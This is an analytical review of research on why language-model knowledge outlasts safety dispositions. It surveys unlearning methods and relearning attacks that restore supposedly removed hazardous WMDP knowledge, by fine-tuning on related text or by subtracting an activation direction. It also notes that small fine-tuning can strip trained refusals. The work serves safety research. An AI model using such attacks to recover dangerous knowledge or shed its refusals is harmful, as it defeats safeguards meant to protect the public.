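# Why some language model traits last and others wear off: what was learned, or when and how much it was trained

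## Two explanations for why some traits last and others wear off

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text in several stages. It learns information about the world, such as dates and chemical facts, and habits of conduct, such as declining to help with a crime. The facts seem to last better than the habits. Researchers who try to delete knowledge from a model often find that it comes back. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites six studies in which models relearned supposedly deleted material from a few examples. Trained refusals are much easier to lose. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that a little fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can make a safety-trained model unsafe again, sometimes even when the data contain nothing harmful.

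According to the content explanation, a trait's durability depends on what the model learned, and knowledge inherently lasts better than dispositions. According to the training-history explanation, durability depends on when the model learned something and from how much data, and facts last only because models usually learn them early and from an enormous amount of text. If the content explanation is right, developers can do little about the fragility of safety training except monitor every later change to the model. If the training-history explanation is right, they could teach the same conduct earlier, or with more data, and expect it to last.

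### The training stages and their sizes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). Midtraining continues with the same objective on a smaller amount of selected, higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

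Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the prompt. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, and each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the kinds that earn high reward more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check of correctness.

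For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Pretraining took 500 billion tokens and midtraining 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning took about 4 billion, from two passes over 2.15 million conversations, and preference optimisation used 270,000 pairs of answers. The models had therefore trained on roughly 140 times as much text before supervised fine-tuning as during it. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety. If those conversations were of average length, they came to less than 300 million tokens, or about one for every two thousand tokens of pretraining and midtraining.

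Other pipelines divide training less unevenly between stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 billion to help it handle long documents. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a related model, gives 3.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of its ordinary chat version. It gives 45.4 billion for the same stage of Olmo 3's reasoning version, which writes out long working before it answers. That is nearly as much as the whole midtraining stage of Tice and colleagues. The stages also overlap in content, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Developers currently tend to train dispositions late and on little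 data, but an experimenter could change both the timing and the amount.

### Knowledge and dispositions

Knowledge here means information about the world that a model can state or use. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving, when the model could act otherwise. For example, a model might not explain how to make a certain poison because it never learned how, or because it knows how but has a disposition to refuse.

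Skills such as arithmetic or programming fit neither definition neatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to perform the task well, compared with the effort of teaching the task from scratch. Tuning here means rewording the prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task without tuning. Under these definitions, skills belong with knowledge, as things the model can do, and a disposition is what the model does without tuning.

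Under this definition, a fact that returns after a few examples is a capability the model never lost. If a model stops refusing after fine-tuning but a few examples would teach it to refuse again, it has likewise kept the capability and lost only the disposition. A comparison is therefore biased towards finding that facts last longer if it counts facts as kept when they can be recovered, but counts refusals as kept only when the model still refuses without new examples.

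The hardest borderline case is knowledge about the assistant itself. A model may have learned that AI assistants decline to help with weapons, and this may be why it declines when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues built their study on that possibility. They trained a model on added information about what AI systems do, drawn from news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and then measured its conduct by which of two actions it chose in a described situation. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. No definition fully separates knowledge from disposition in such cases, but a workable rule is to classify a trait by what the experimenter measures, so that a correct statement counts as knowledge and a choice between open actions counts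 as a disposition.

### The content explanation

The reasoning behind the content explanation comes from a debate about how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, then corrects the belief in a way that fits with everything else the system predicts. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Goals are not corrected in this way, because any goal that produces good behaviour on the training cases will pass, however badly it would do on other cases.

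Nate Soares illustrated the same idea in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by comparing good reasoning to a well. Many different kinds of training push a system into this well, because they all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. But he argued that good reasoning doesn't determine what the system uses it for, and that no similarly strong well pulls the system towards what its designers want. Soares concluded that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and predicted that at some point a system's abilities would improve sharply while its good behaviour broke down.

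Experiments with game-playing agents had already shown something similar on a small scale. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in CoinRun, a video game that rewards them only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the training data could not determine which goal the agents should learn. Langosco and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which correspond roughly to an understanding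 of how the environment works, from goals, which correspond roughly to the reward. The content explanation depends on much the same distinction.

Shah and colleagues noted that two settings of the weights can perform equally well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in leanings and on chance, such as the random starting weights. They also found an example in a language model, though it involved prompting and no change of weights. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It got the arithmetic right, but it had picked up the aim of asking at least one question before answering. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*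 (2022) adds that if an agent plans with a model of the world and a faulty model of reward, improving the model of the world makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

None of these works is about durability under retraining, so the content explanation needs a further argument. The strongest version starts from the way facts support one another. Much ordinary text bears on whether Paris is in France, directly or by implication, so later training on almost anything tends to confirm the fact, and if a developer deletes it, the model can work it out from the many related facts that remain. Barez and colleagues describe this difficulty for dangerous knowledge, where a model may reconstruct a deleted chemical synthesis route by recombining harmless chemistry it has kept. A refusal has no such support. A later dataset of recipes or computer code has no bearing on whether the model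 should decline to write malware, so if training on it happens to disturb the refusal, no error signal will restore it.

The argument is strong for well-connected facts but weak for isolated ones. Hardly any text depends on the birthday of an obscure clerk, so a false belief about it would barely worsen a model's predictions. The content explanation therefore implies that some knowledge should be as fragile as any disposition, which makes the explanation less simple than its slogan suggests.

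The evidence on goals is also less one-sided than the CoinRun result suggests. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. The original data had left the goal ambiguous, and a small amount of the right data did much to resolve that. The maze needed more variation, as the agents kept using location as a guide until the corner region in which the goal could appear was quite large. Soares's general claim is also disputed. Beren Millidge has argued the reverse, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities, and Quintin Pope has disputed the analogy with human evolution on which Soares relies. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the exchange, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how far AI systems will act on their own or under supervision.

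### The training-history explanation

The rival explanation is that how long a trait lasts depends on when and how much it was trained, not on any special property of facts. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same kind of loss with the same kind of weight update, and the update rule does not distinguish facts from habits. If one lasts and the other does not, the natural place to look for the cause is the training schedule. This explanation contains two claims that writers often treat as one.

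One explanation is about timing. A trait that the model acquires early may be harder to change because so much later learning builds on it. Tice and colleagues write that early-acquired tendencies may be difficult to overwrite, but the reason they give is that pretraining accounts for most of the compute and data, which is a point about volume. One could equally expect the latest training to have the strongest effect, since no later training has weakened it.

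The other claim is that the more data a model learned a trait from, the more later data it takes to shift that trait. Ji and colleagues, the main source for this claim, argue that further fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one. They call this tendency elasticity.

Timing and volume can vary independently in ordinary training. A fact that occurs in three documents of a pretraining corpus comes early but with very little data, while the 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning examples in Olmo 3 come late. The volume claim is therefore presumably about the amount of data that bears on the particular trait, rather than the size of the stage that contains it. Timing is also hard to isolate, because a change of stage usually brings a change of method. In *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, the learning rate, which sets how far each update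 moves the weights, is 25 times lower in preference optimisation than in supervised fine-tuning. An experiment that moves a trait from one stage to another may therefore change the size of the updates and the form of the loss as well as the timing.

### What each explanation predicts

In ordinary training, what a model learns varies together with when and how much it is trained on it. Models learn most of their facts early, from a lot of text, and most of their assistant-like behavior late, from little. So when facts outlast refusals, we cannot tell whether the content or the training history is responsible. The table lists each explanation's predictions for the usual and unusual combinations of the two.

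| | Learned in pretraining (early, much data) | Taught in post-training (late, little data) |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Content: durable. Training history: durable. | Content: durable. Training history: fragile. |
| **Disposition** | Content: fragile. Training history: durable. | Content: fragile. Training history: fragile. |

Both explanations predict that pretrained facts last and that refusals taught in post-training wear off, which are the two cases behind the original puzzle. Their predictions differ for facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run and for dispositions learned in pretraining, so experiments can help distinguish them by deliberately creating one of these unusual combinations. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case a fact taught late should be less durable than a pretrained fact but more durable than a refusal taught equally late from equally little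 data.

The traits in any such comparison have to start at similar strength, because a fact that the model has barely learned will vanish easily even if facts generally last. The table also treats early training and plentiful data as one condition. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to vary either the timing or the amount of data while keeping the other fixed.

### Three measures of durability

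Researchers call a trait durable on the strength of quite different tests.

- **Survival under unrelated fine-tuning.** The experimenter trains the model on something that has nothing to do with the trait, such as summarising documents, and checks whether the trait is still there. Nobody is trying to remove it.
- **Cost of deliberate removal.** The experimenter sets out to erase the trait and records how much data and computation this takes and how much else the model loses on the way. For knowledge, such training is called unlearning, though Barez and colleagues define the term to cover behaviours as well.
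- **Return after removal.** Once the trait appears to be gone, the experimenter retrains the model on a little relevant data and checks how much comes back. Barez and colleagues list robustness to relearning as a separate dimension on which to judge unlearning, apart from whether the removal worked in the first place and whether it spared the model's other abilities.

A trait can be durable by one of these measures and fragile by another. A fact might be easy to suppress but quick to return, which would make it fragile when judged by how hard it is to remove and durable when judged by how readily it comes back. Its return also depends on how it was removed, because a technique that only stops the model from stating a fact leaves more to recover than one that erases the fact from the weights.

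Facts and refusals have been judged by different tests. The evidence that facts last comes largely from their return after unlearning, while the evidence that refusals wear off comes from fine-tuning that removes them, including fine-tuning on harmless data. A fair comparison would use the same test for both, for instance by counting how many examples it takes to restore refusals after fine-tuning has removed them. If refusals came back as quickly as facts do, much of the apparent difference would be due to the choice of test.

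All three measures involve a change to the model's weights. Generalisation concerns how the model behaves when the situation changes and the weights stay the same. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but complies when the same request arrives in an unusual format has a narrow disposition, which may or may not be fragile. The CoinRun agents also generalised badly, but Langosco and colleagues did not test how much retraining it would take to make an agent that runs to the right seek the coin instead. Their 2% result came from agents that met the displaced coins during their original training, so it shows how to teach the right goal but not how hard it would be to replace a wrong one.

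## What relearning attacks recover, and why that fits both explanations

Unlearned facts can return after retraining. What this shows about their durability depends on what unlearning changed in the network and whether the retraining could have taught the answers from scratch.

### How unlearning works

An unlearning run uses two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set stands in for everything it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It changes the weights so as to raise the loss, which makes the correct continuation less and less likely. The loss has no ceiling, because −log p grows without limit as the probability p of the correct token approaches zero, so a long run can ruin the model's command of language along with the fact. Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

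L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary losses on the two sets, and α sets how strongly training protects the retained material. With α = 0 the method reduces to gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection works on the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In its best-known version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), training pulls the activations that forget texts produce at one layer towards a fixed random vector, so that later layers receive something close to noise. It also holds the activations for retain texts where they were. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied a close relative of RMU with this loss:

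L = α_f · E‖h(x_f) − (h₀(x_f) + c·u)‖² + α_r · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation that the model being trained produces for a text x, and h₀(x) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The random vector u has length one, c sets the size of the shift, and E averages over forget texts x_f or retain texts x_r. The first term shifts the activations for forget texts by c·u, and the second keeps the activations for retain texts close to their original values. RMU's target for forget texts is the random vector alone, without the original activation added.

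By ordinary measures this works well. Dang and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing among four options gives. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The shift has to stay the same throughout training. With a new random vector at every step, successive updates cancelled out and WMDP accuracy fell only to 53.1%.

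Neither loss measures whether the fact is still in the weights. Gradient difference favours any change that makes the answer improbable, and representation misdirection favours any change that moves one layer's activations. Dang and colleagues updated one type of weight matrix in only three layers, which left most of the network unchanged from pretraining.

### The retraining test

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small dataset with the ordinary next-token loss, then asks the test questions again. The attacker needs either the model's weights or access to a service that fine-tunes it on customers' data. If the dataset contains the answers, a high score is ambiguous, because the training may have either uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again.

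Some earlier studies dealt with this by counting training steps or examples, assuming that a model recovers a hidden fact faster than it can learn a new one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that this approach has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would be too few for real learning. They designed a test in which the attacker never trains the model on the facts used for scoring.

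They began by defining removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) if the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been 1949. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

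I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The mutual information I is how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about Y. For a question with two equally likely answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The definition is suitable only for questions whose answers can't be guessed from general knowledge, because a model can rule out an absurd founding date without having learned the right one.

This is a stricter standard than a low test score. A model that reliably avoids the right option on four-option questions scores below 25%, but anyone who noticed the pattern could infer the answer from the option it avoids. Gradient ascent on the true answer could in principle cause this, and so could training on all the wrong options, since the only option left out is the right one.

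Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

1. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into five groups of 157.
2. They ran unlearning on all five groups.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all. This training portion is called T.
4. They measured accuracy on the remaining group, V.

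Because the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach the answers in V. If accuracy on V rises, those answers must already have been in the weights. The attack can work because unlearning suppressed both sets in the same run, so training that undoes the suppression for T may also undo it for V. For example, retraining the model on the year Pac-Man came out might help it to state again the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.

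Deeb and Roger state the developer's aim as a contest with the attacker:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

The developer looks for the unlearning procedure that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the best attack that uses only the weights and T, averaged over random splits. Retraining on T is only one such attack, so its score gives a minimum for how much information remains. For example, if an attacker correctly answered 90% of two-choice questions whose answers were equally likely, the weights would have to hold at least 0.53 bits about the average answer. A failed attack doesn't give a maximum, because another attack might recover more.

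Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three collections of facts from its pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP that excluded near-duplicates and questions testing a skill. For MMLU, the researchers grouped the subjects into categories that share little information. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained material by at most 5% of its original value.

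Their summary measure is the recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score.

Suppose the original model scores 70% on V, and 72% after retraining on T. Unlearning lowers its score to 32%, and retraining on T then raises it to 66%. The recovery rate is 66/72, or about 92%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so even a model with no trace of the facts would have a recovery rate of 25/72, or about 35%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the recovery rate in this example is (66 − 25)/(72 − 25), or about 87%.

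Deeb and Roger report recovery rates above 88% with all three unlearning methods for facts learned in pretraining. Each accuracy is measured on 314 questions across two choices of V, so it is uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points. This uncertainty is too small to change the conclusion that most of the apparent forgetting was suppression.

The conclusion holds only if V can't be inferred from T. To check this, the researchers invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never learned them and trained it only on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The check covers only the invented birth years. T and V may overlap more in the historical dates and exam questions, but the overlap would have to be very large to account for almost complete recovery.

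Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining worked only because the unlearning was too gentle, since it had to spare the retained material. They applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and retraining on T still brought back much of the accuracy on V. Retraining recovered the knowledge after RepNoise too, a method designed to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, though this took a wider search over learning rates and training lengths.

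They also checked whether the test could detect suppression aimed at particular facts. They first taught a model invented birthdays to 98% accuracy while changing only the first half of its layers. They then trained the model to unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set, so the knowledge had to remain in the early layers. Accuracy fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. The retraining attack quickly raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

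The test could still miss some hidden knowledge. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might leave the suppression of V in place. The test also needs facts that can be separated from one another, so it does not apply to a general skill such as programming.

### What kind of text brings knowledge back

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried relearning from harmless public material instead. They unlearned the hazardous subjects of WMDP from two open models, chose 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer, and gathered public articles on related topics. A GPT model used these articles to write paragraphs of general background. The researchers made sure none of this text directly answered a test question.

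They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, relearning raised the average grade from 1.27 to 6.2, close to the level before unlearning. Plain fine-tuning reversed all five unlearning methods they tried.

These grades are weaker evidence about facts than Deeb and Roger's accuracies because the judge rated the quality of a reply. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing garbled text, so some of the rise in grades may be restored fluency. For RMU, recovery also depended on the type of test. Hu and colleagues easily restored a model's performance on multiple-choice questions but could not effectively restore its ability to complete sentences.

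In a smaller experiment, they looked at why retraining on related text brings back unlearned material. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model began to add "Mark" again, and did so more often the more times the pair had occurred in the original lists. After the longest retraining, the pair returned in 100% of cases if it had occurred seven times, 97% if five, 23% if three and 0% if one.

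Hu and colleagues use the number of repetitions to measure how closely the two names are associated. That number also measures how much training the association received, and the kind of content did not change. The result therefore gives some support to the training-history explanation's claim about training volume, though only for a pair of names in a memorised list.

Recovery also depended on the text used for relearning. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every case, while lists of English women's names restored it in 20% of cases and gibberish in 9%.

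In 2026, Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models unlearned with representation misdirection. They fine-tuned these models on between 5 and 1,000 texts from the forget set, a closely related collection, or Wikipedia. A small number of forget-set or related texts fully restored the knowledge, but Wikipedia texts did not. Fine-tuning on just five biology texts from the forget set raised accuracy on 1,273 biology questions, far more than five texts could answer, from 26.8% to 59.0%. The original model scored 63.9%.

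Training on five cybersecurity texts even raised accuracy on biology to 58.1%, though those texts can hardly have taught the model biology. The researchers had unlearned both subjects together, so training on one more likely undid a suppression common to both.

Wikipedia text may have failed because Dang and colleagues had used another portion of the same Wikipedia collection as their retain set. Unlearning had therefore trained the model to process such text just as the original model did, and more training on it would do little to change the suppressed part of the network. However, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that unrelated data also improved models that had undergone other kinds of unlearning, only more slowly than the forget set did.

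Some of the 2026 variants did resist relearning from a few examples. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with directions that correspond to truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. After fine-tuning on five biology texts, those models scored 25.3%, 29.1% and 44.8% respectively on the biology questions.

Another attack showed that even these models had kept the knowledge. The researchers averaged the difference between the unlearned and original models' activations, then removed that direction from the unlearned model. Accuracy rose to between 62.5% and 63.8% for the random vector and all three alternatives. The attack needs a copy of the original model, but an average difference could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Dang and colleagues accept that their method may mask knowledge without erasing it.

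### Harsher unlearning and a newer method

If gentle unlearning only suppresses facts, a harsher version might destroy them. Xu and colleagues tested this on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using scientific abstracts and computer code as the material to forget. They sent the model 100 removal requests in succession, then fine-tuned it on as much data as the forget set contained. The table shows their results for gradient ascent at two learning rates when the relearning data was the forget set itself.

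| Learning rate | Measure | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forget-set accuracy | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Retain-set accuracy | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forget-set accuracy | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Retain-set accuracy | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the lower rate, the model seemed to have lost almost everything, but one brief round of fine-tuning restored it. The fine-tuning used the forget set, so the recovery in the first row could partly be new learning. That is much less likely for the retained material, which was not in the relearning data and still returned to almost its original level. At the higher rate, neither the forget-set material nor the model's other abilities came back.

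Xu and colleagues also measured how far the internal activations had moved. At the lower rate, their measure of average displacement on the forget set was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after relearning. At the higher rate, it was 133 after unlearning and 105 after relearning. They attribute the difference to the size and spread of the weight changes. A small change near the output can sharply reduce the probability of an answer while the earlier layers keep almost all of their structure. Large changes in many layers compound until brief training can no longer repair them.

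Developers want unlearning to remove the targeted knowledge permanently and leave everything else intact. Xu and colleagues found one partial example with a method called WAGLE, which updates only selected influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. Accuracy on retained material dropped moderately, from 65.5% to 55.9% after unlearning, and recovered to 58.3% after relearning. In another run, relearning on unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%. But the WAGLE attacks used none of the forget set, while in the main experiments a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance. The researchers therefore call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

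Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, present a newer method that tries to control the damage more closely. It raises the model's uncertainty about each token of the forget text but stops once the uncertainty reaches a set level, with the loss

L_forget = average over tokens of max(0, τ · log V − H(p))

H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction. Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is 0.7. Entropy reaches its maximum, log V, when every token is equally likely. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also trains on retained text to repair earlier damage.

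The method did well on ordinary tests. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, it eliminated verbatim recall and scored 0.638 for retained knowledge, compared with 0.687 for a model retrained without the forget set. On another benchmark, about invented authors, it withstood prompt-only attacks, including reworded questions and optimised strings meant to draw out the answers. But the performance of both the method and PDU, one of its strongest rivals, degraded after a single pass of fine-tuning on the original forget data.

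This attack gave the attacker much more help than Deeb and Roger's did. It supplied all the deleted answers, so even a model that had never learned them would have improved. The benchmark's facts also came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The result shows that BLADE does not stop a model from relearning the material, but it does not show how much had survived. BLADE's design gives a clearer reason to doubt that it erases anything. It freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, so switching these off restores the original model.

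### Why both explanations predict the recovery

If relearning restores a fact without teaching it again, the fact must have survived unlearning, which also means the unlearning was too shallow to remove it. These are two descriptions of the same observation, and neither explains why the fact lasted longer than the suppression.

An unlearned model of this kind has kept a fact and gained a tendency not to state it. That tendency is a disposition as defined above, because the model could give the answer but does something else. The model also acquired it last and from little data. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps on batches of four texts, each no longer than 500 tokens. That comes to up to about one million tokens of forget text, or two million if every step covered both subjects, while Olmo 3's pretraining ran to trillions. Only part of either total bears on any given fact, so the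 ratio for a single fact is unknown, but unlearning is clearly very brief compared with the training before it.

A relearning attack therefore compares a fact from pretraining with a disposition from a short, late run. These are the two cases in the earlier table on which the explanations agree, so both predict that the fact will outlast the suppression. In terms of probability,

P(recovery | content) / P(recovery | training history) ≈ 1

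and evidence with a ratio near one should not change anyone's relative confidence in the two explanations. More examples of the same kind will not help either, however many methods and models they cover.

Deeb and Roger chose facts that were hard to infer from one another, and most of these still came back. It seems that the facts themselves had survived, which weakens one possible defense of the content explanation, that the model reconstructs deleted facts from related ones it has kept. The result does not refute the content explanation, though, because a well-known historical date has plenty of support elsewhere in pretraining text, and that support may be what made it hard to erase.

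The more often a name pair had occurred in the original lists, the more often it came back, which fits the training-history explanation. The content explanation also allows a poorly supported fact to be fragile, so losing a fact that appeared only once fits both.

The recovery may also depend mostly on the unlearning algorithm. Xu and colleagues' account, that unlearning makes small changes near the output, would apply to dispositions as well as facts. If it is right, a refusal that fine-tuning has suppressed through the same kind of changes should also return after brief retraining. None of these experiments measured whether it does.

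### Comparisons that would tell them apart

A more informative experiment would keep the unlearning method and the relearning attack the same and change either the content or its training history.

- **Facts with different histories.** Researchers could teach a model similar facts in pretraining and in a short fine-tuning run, bring them to equal accuracy, and apply the same unlearning and retraining to both. Less recovery for the facts taught late would favour the training-history explanation. Deeb and Roger made one comparison of this kind, and with two of their three methods far less of the fine-tuned knowledge returned.
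- **A fact and a disposition with the same history.** Both would come from the same stage and a similar amount of data. If the fact still recovered much better, that would favour the content explanation.
- **A disposition from pretraining.** Researchers could build a habit into a model's pretraining data, suppress it with a short run at the end, and test whether it returns. If it came back as readily as a fact, that would favour the training-history explanation.
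- **Different amounts of data.** With the content and the stage fixed, researchers could vary how many documents teach a trait.

The retraining test needs adjusting to measure dispositions. Researchers could suppress a model's refusals on many topics, retrain it to refuse on some of them, and test it on the rest. But refusals, unlike dates, are not independent of each other. A model that learns to refuse requests about weapons may start to refuse requests about fraud, even if it never did so before. The researchers would therefore also need to give the same retraining to a second model that had never learned to refuse. Only the difference between the two models would count as recovery.

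Tests of whether an attack recovers facts need a comparable baseline wherever the attack data might reveal the answers. The most direct baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. Researchers can approximate one by filtering the pretraining data or by distillation, which trains a new network on the unlearned model's outputs.

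## Facts taught late, by brief fine-tuning

Comparing two facts, rather than a fact and a disposition, isolates the effect of how and when the model learned each one. If knowledge lasts simply because it is knowledge, a fact learned in a short fine-tuning run should be about as hard to remove as one learned in pretraining.

### The invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger also tested one set of facts taught late. They fine-tuned a model on names and birth years they had invented, then ran the same unlearning and retraining test they used for the historical dates and exam questions.

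Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers both left recovery rates below 35% for facts taught by brief fine-tuning, compared with above 88% for facts from pretraining.

A recovery rate of 35% may mean that almost no knowledge of the birthdays remained, because a model with no knowledge of them scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 35%, which is within the margin of error of that baseline. The two methods had apparently removed nearly all the knowledge that the attack could detect.

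After RMU, however, the recovery rate for the birthdays was high, as it was for pretrained facts. So the model had learned the birthdays well enough for them to survive some kinds of unlearning. If RMU leaves both early and late facts recoverable, recovering a pretrained fact after RMU doesn't show that pretraining made it durable. The recovery rates for the two kinds of fact differed only after the other two methods.

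The experiment that kept the birthdays in the first half of the network supports the same conclusion, since gradient difference could change only the second half and retraining brought the birthdays back. Gradient difference can evidently erase a late fact if it can change the weights that hold it, and otherwise only hides the fact. This doesn't explain why it erased the birthdays but not the pretrained facts when it could change the whole network.

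Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they note that they tried only one fine-tuned dataset and leave the general question open. The birthdays and historical dates also differed in ways other than training stage. The retained material was exam questions for the birthdays but educational web text for the historical dates, and a random birth year lacks the surrounding history of a famous event.

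### Removing real and invented people

Other researchers have compared how quickly unlearning removes the two kinds of fact, or how much other knowledge it removes along with them. These tests don't show whether the removed knowledge would return after retraining, so they complement the birthday result but don't replicate it.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget everything about a person. For late facts, they fine-tuned the model on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, and picked 20 authors as targets. For early facts, they used 20 celebrities with 20 questions each, keeping only questions the model already answered correctly. They applied five unlearning methods to one person at a time and averaged the results.

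The difference appeared in the damage to knowledge of people who were not targets. When the target was a celebrity, knowledge of other entities declined in step with the model's other knowledge. When the target was an invented author, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of other entities more than the rest of the model's knowledge. Tests on the chat version of the model scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. After gradient ascent on one invented author, the score for other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.64. The score for real authors fell only from 0.93 to 0.88, and for general facts from 0.88 to 0.86.

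Part of this gap has little to do with durability. Preference optimisation trained the model to answer "I don't know", and the score for the other invented authors fell to 0.08. But the model still gave their correct answers an average probability of 0.72, and its accuracy at picking the right answer from a list only fell from 0.63 to 0.59. It had mostly learned to refuse questions of that type. The retain set may also have contributed to the gap, because it consisted of general-knowledge questions and so protected pretrained facts more directly than invented ones. In the comparison with celebrities, the three methods that did extra damage all used a retain set, while plain gradient ascent, which uses none, did not.

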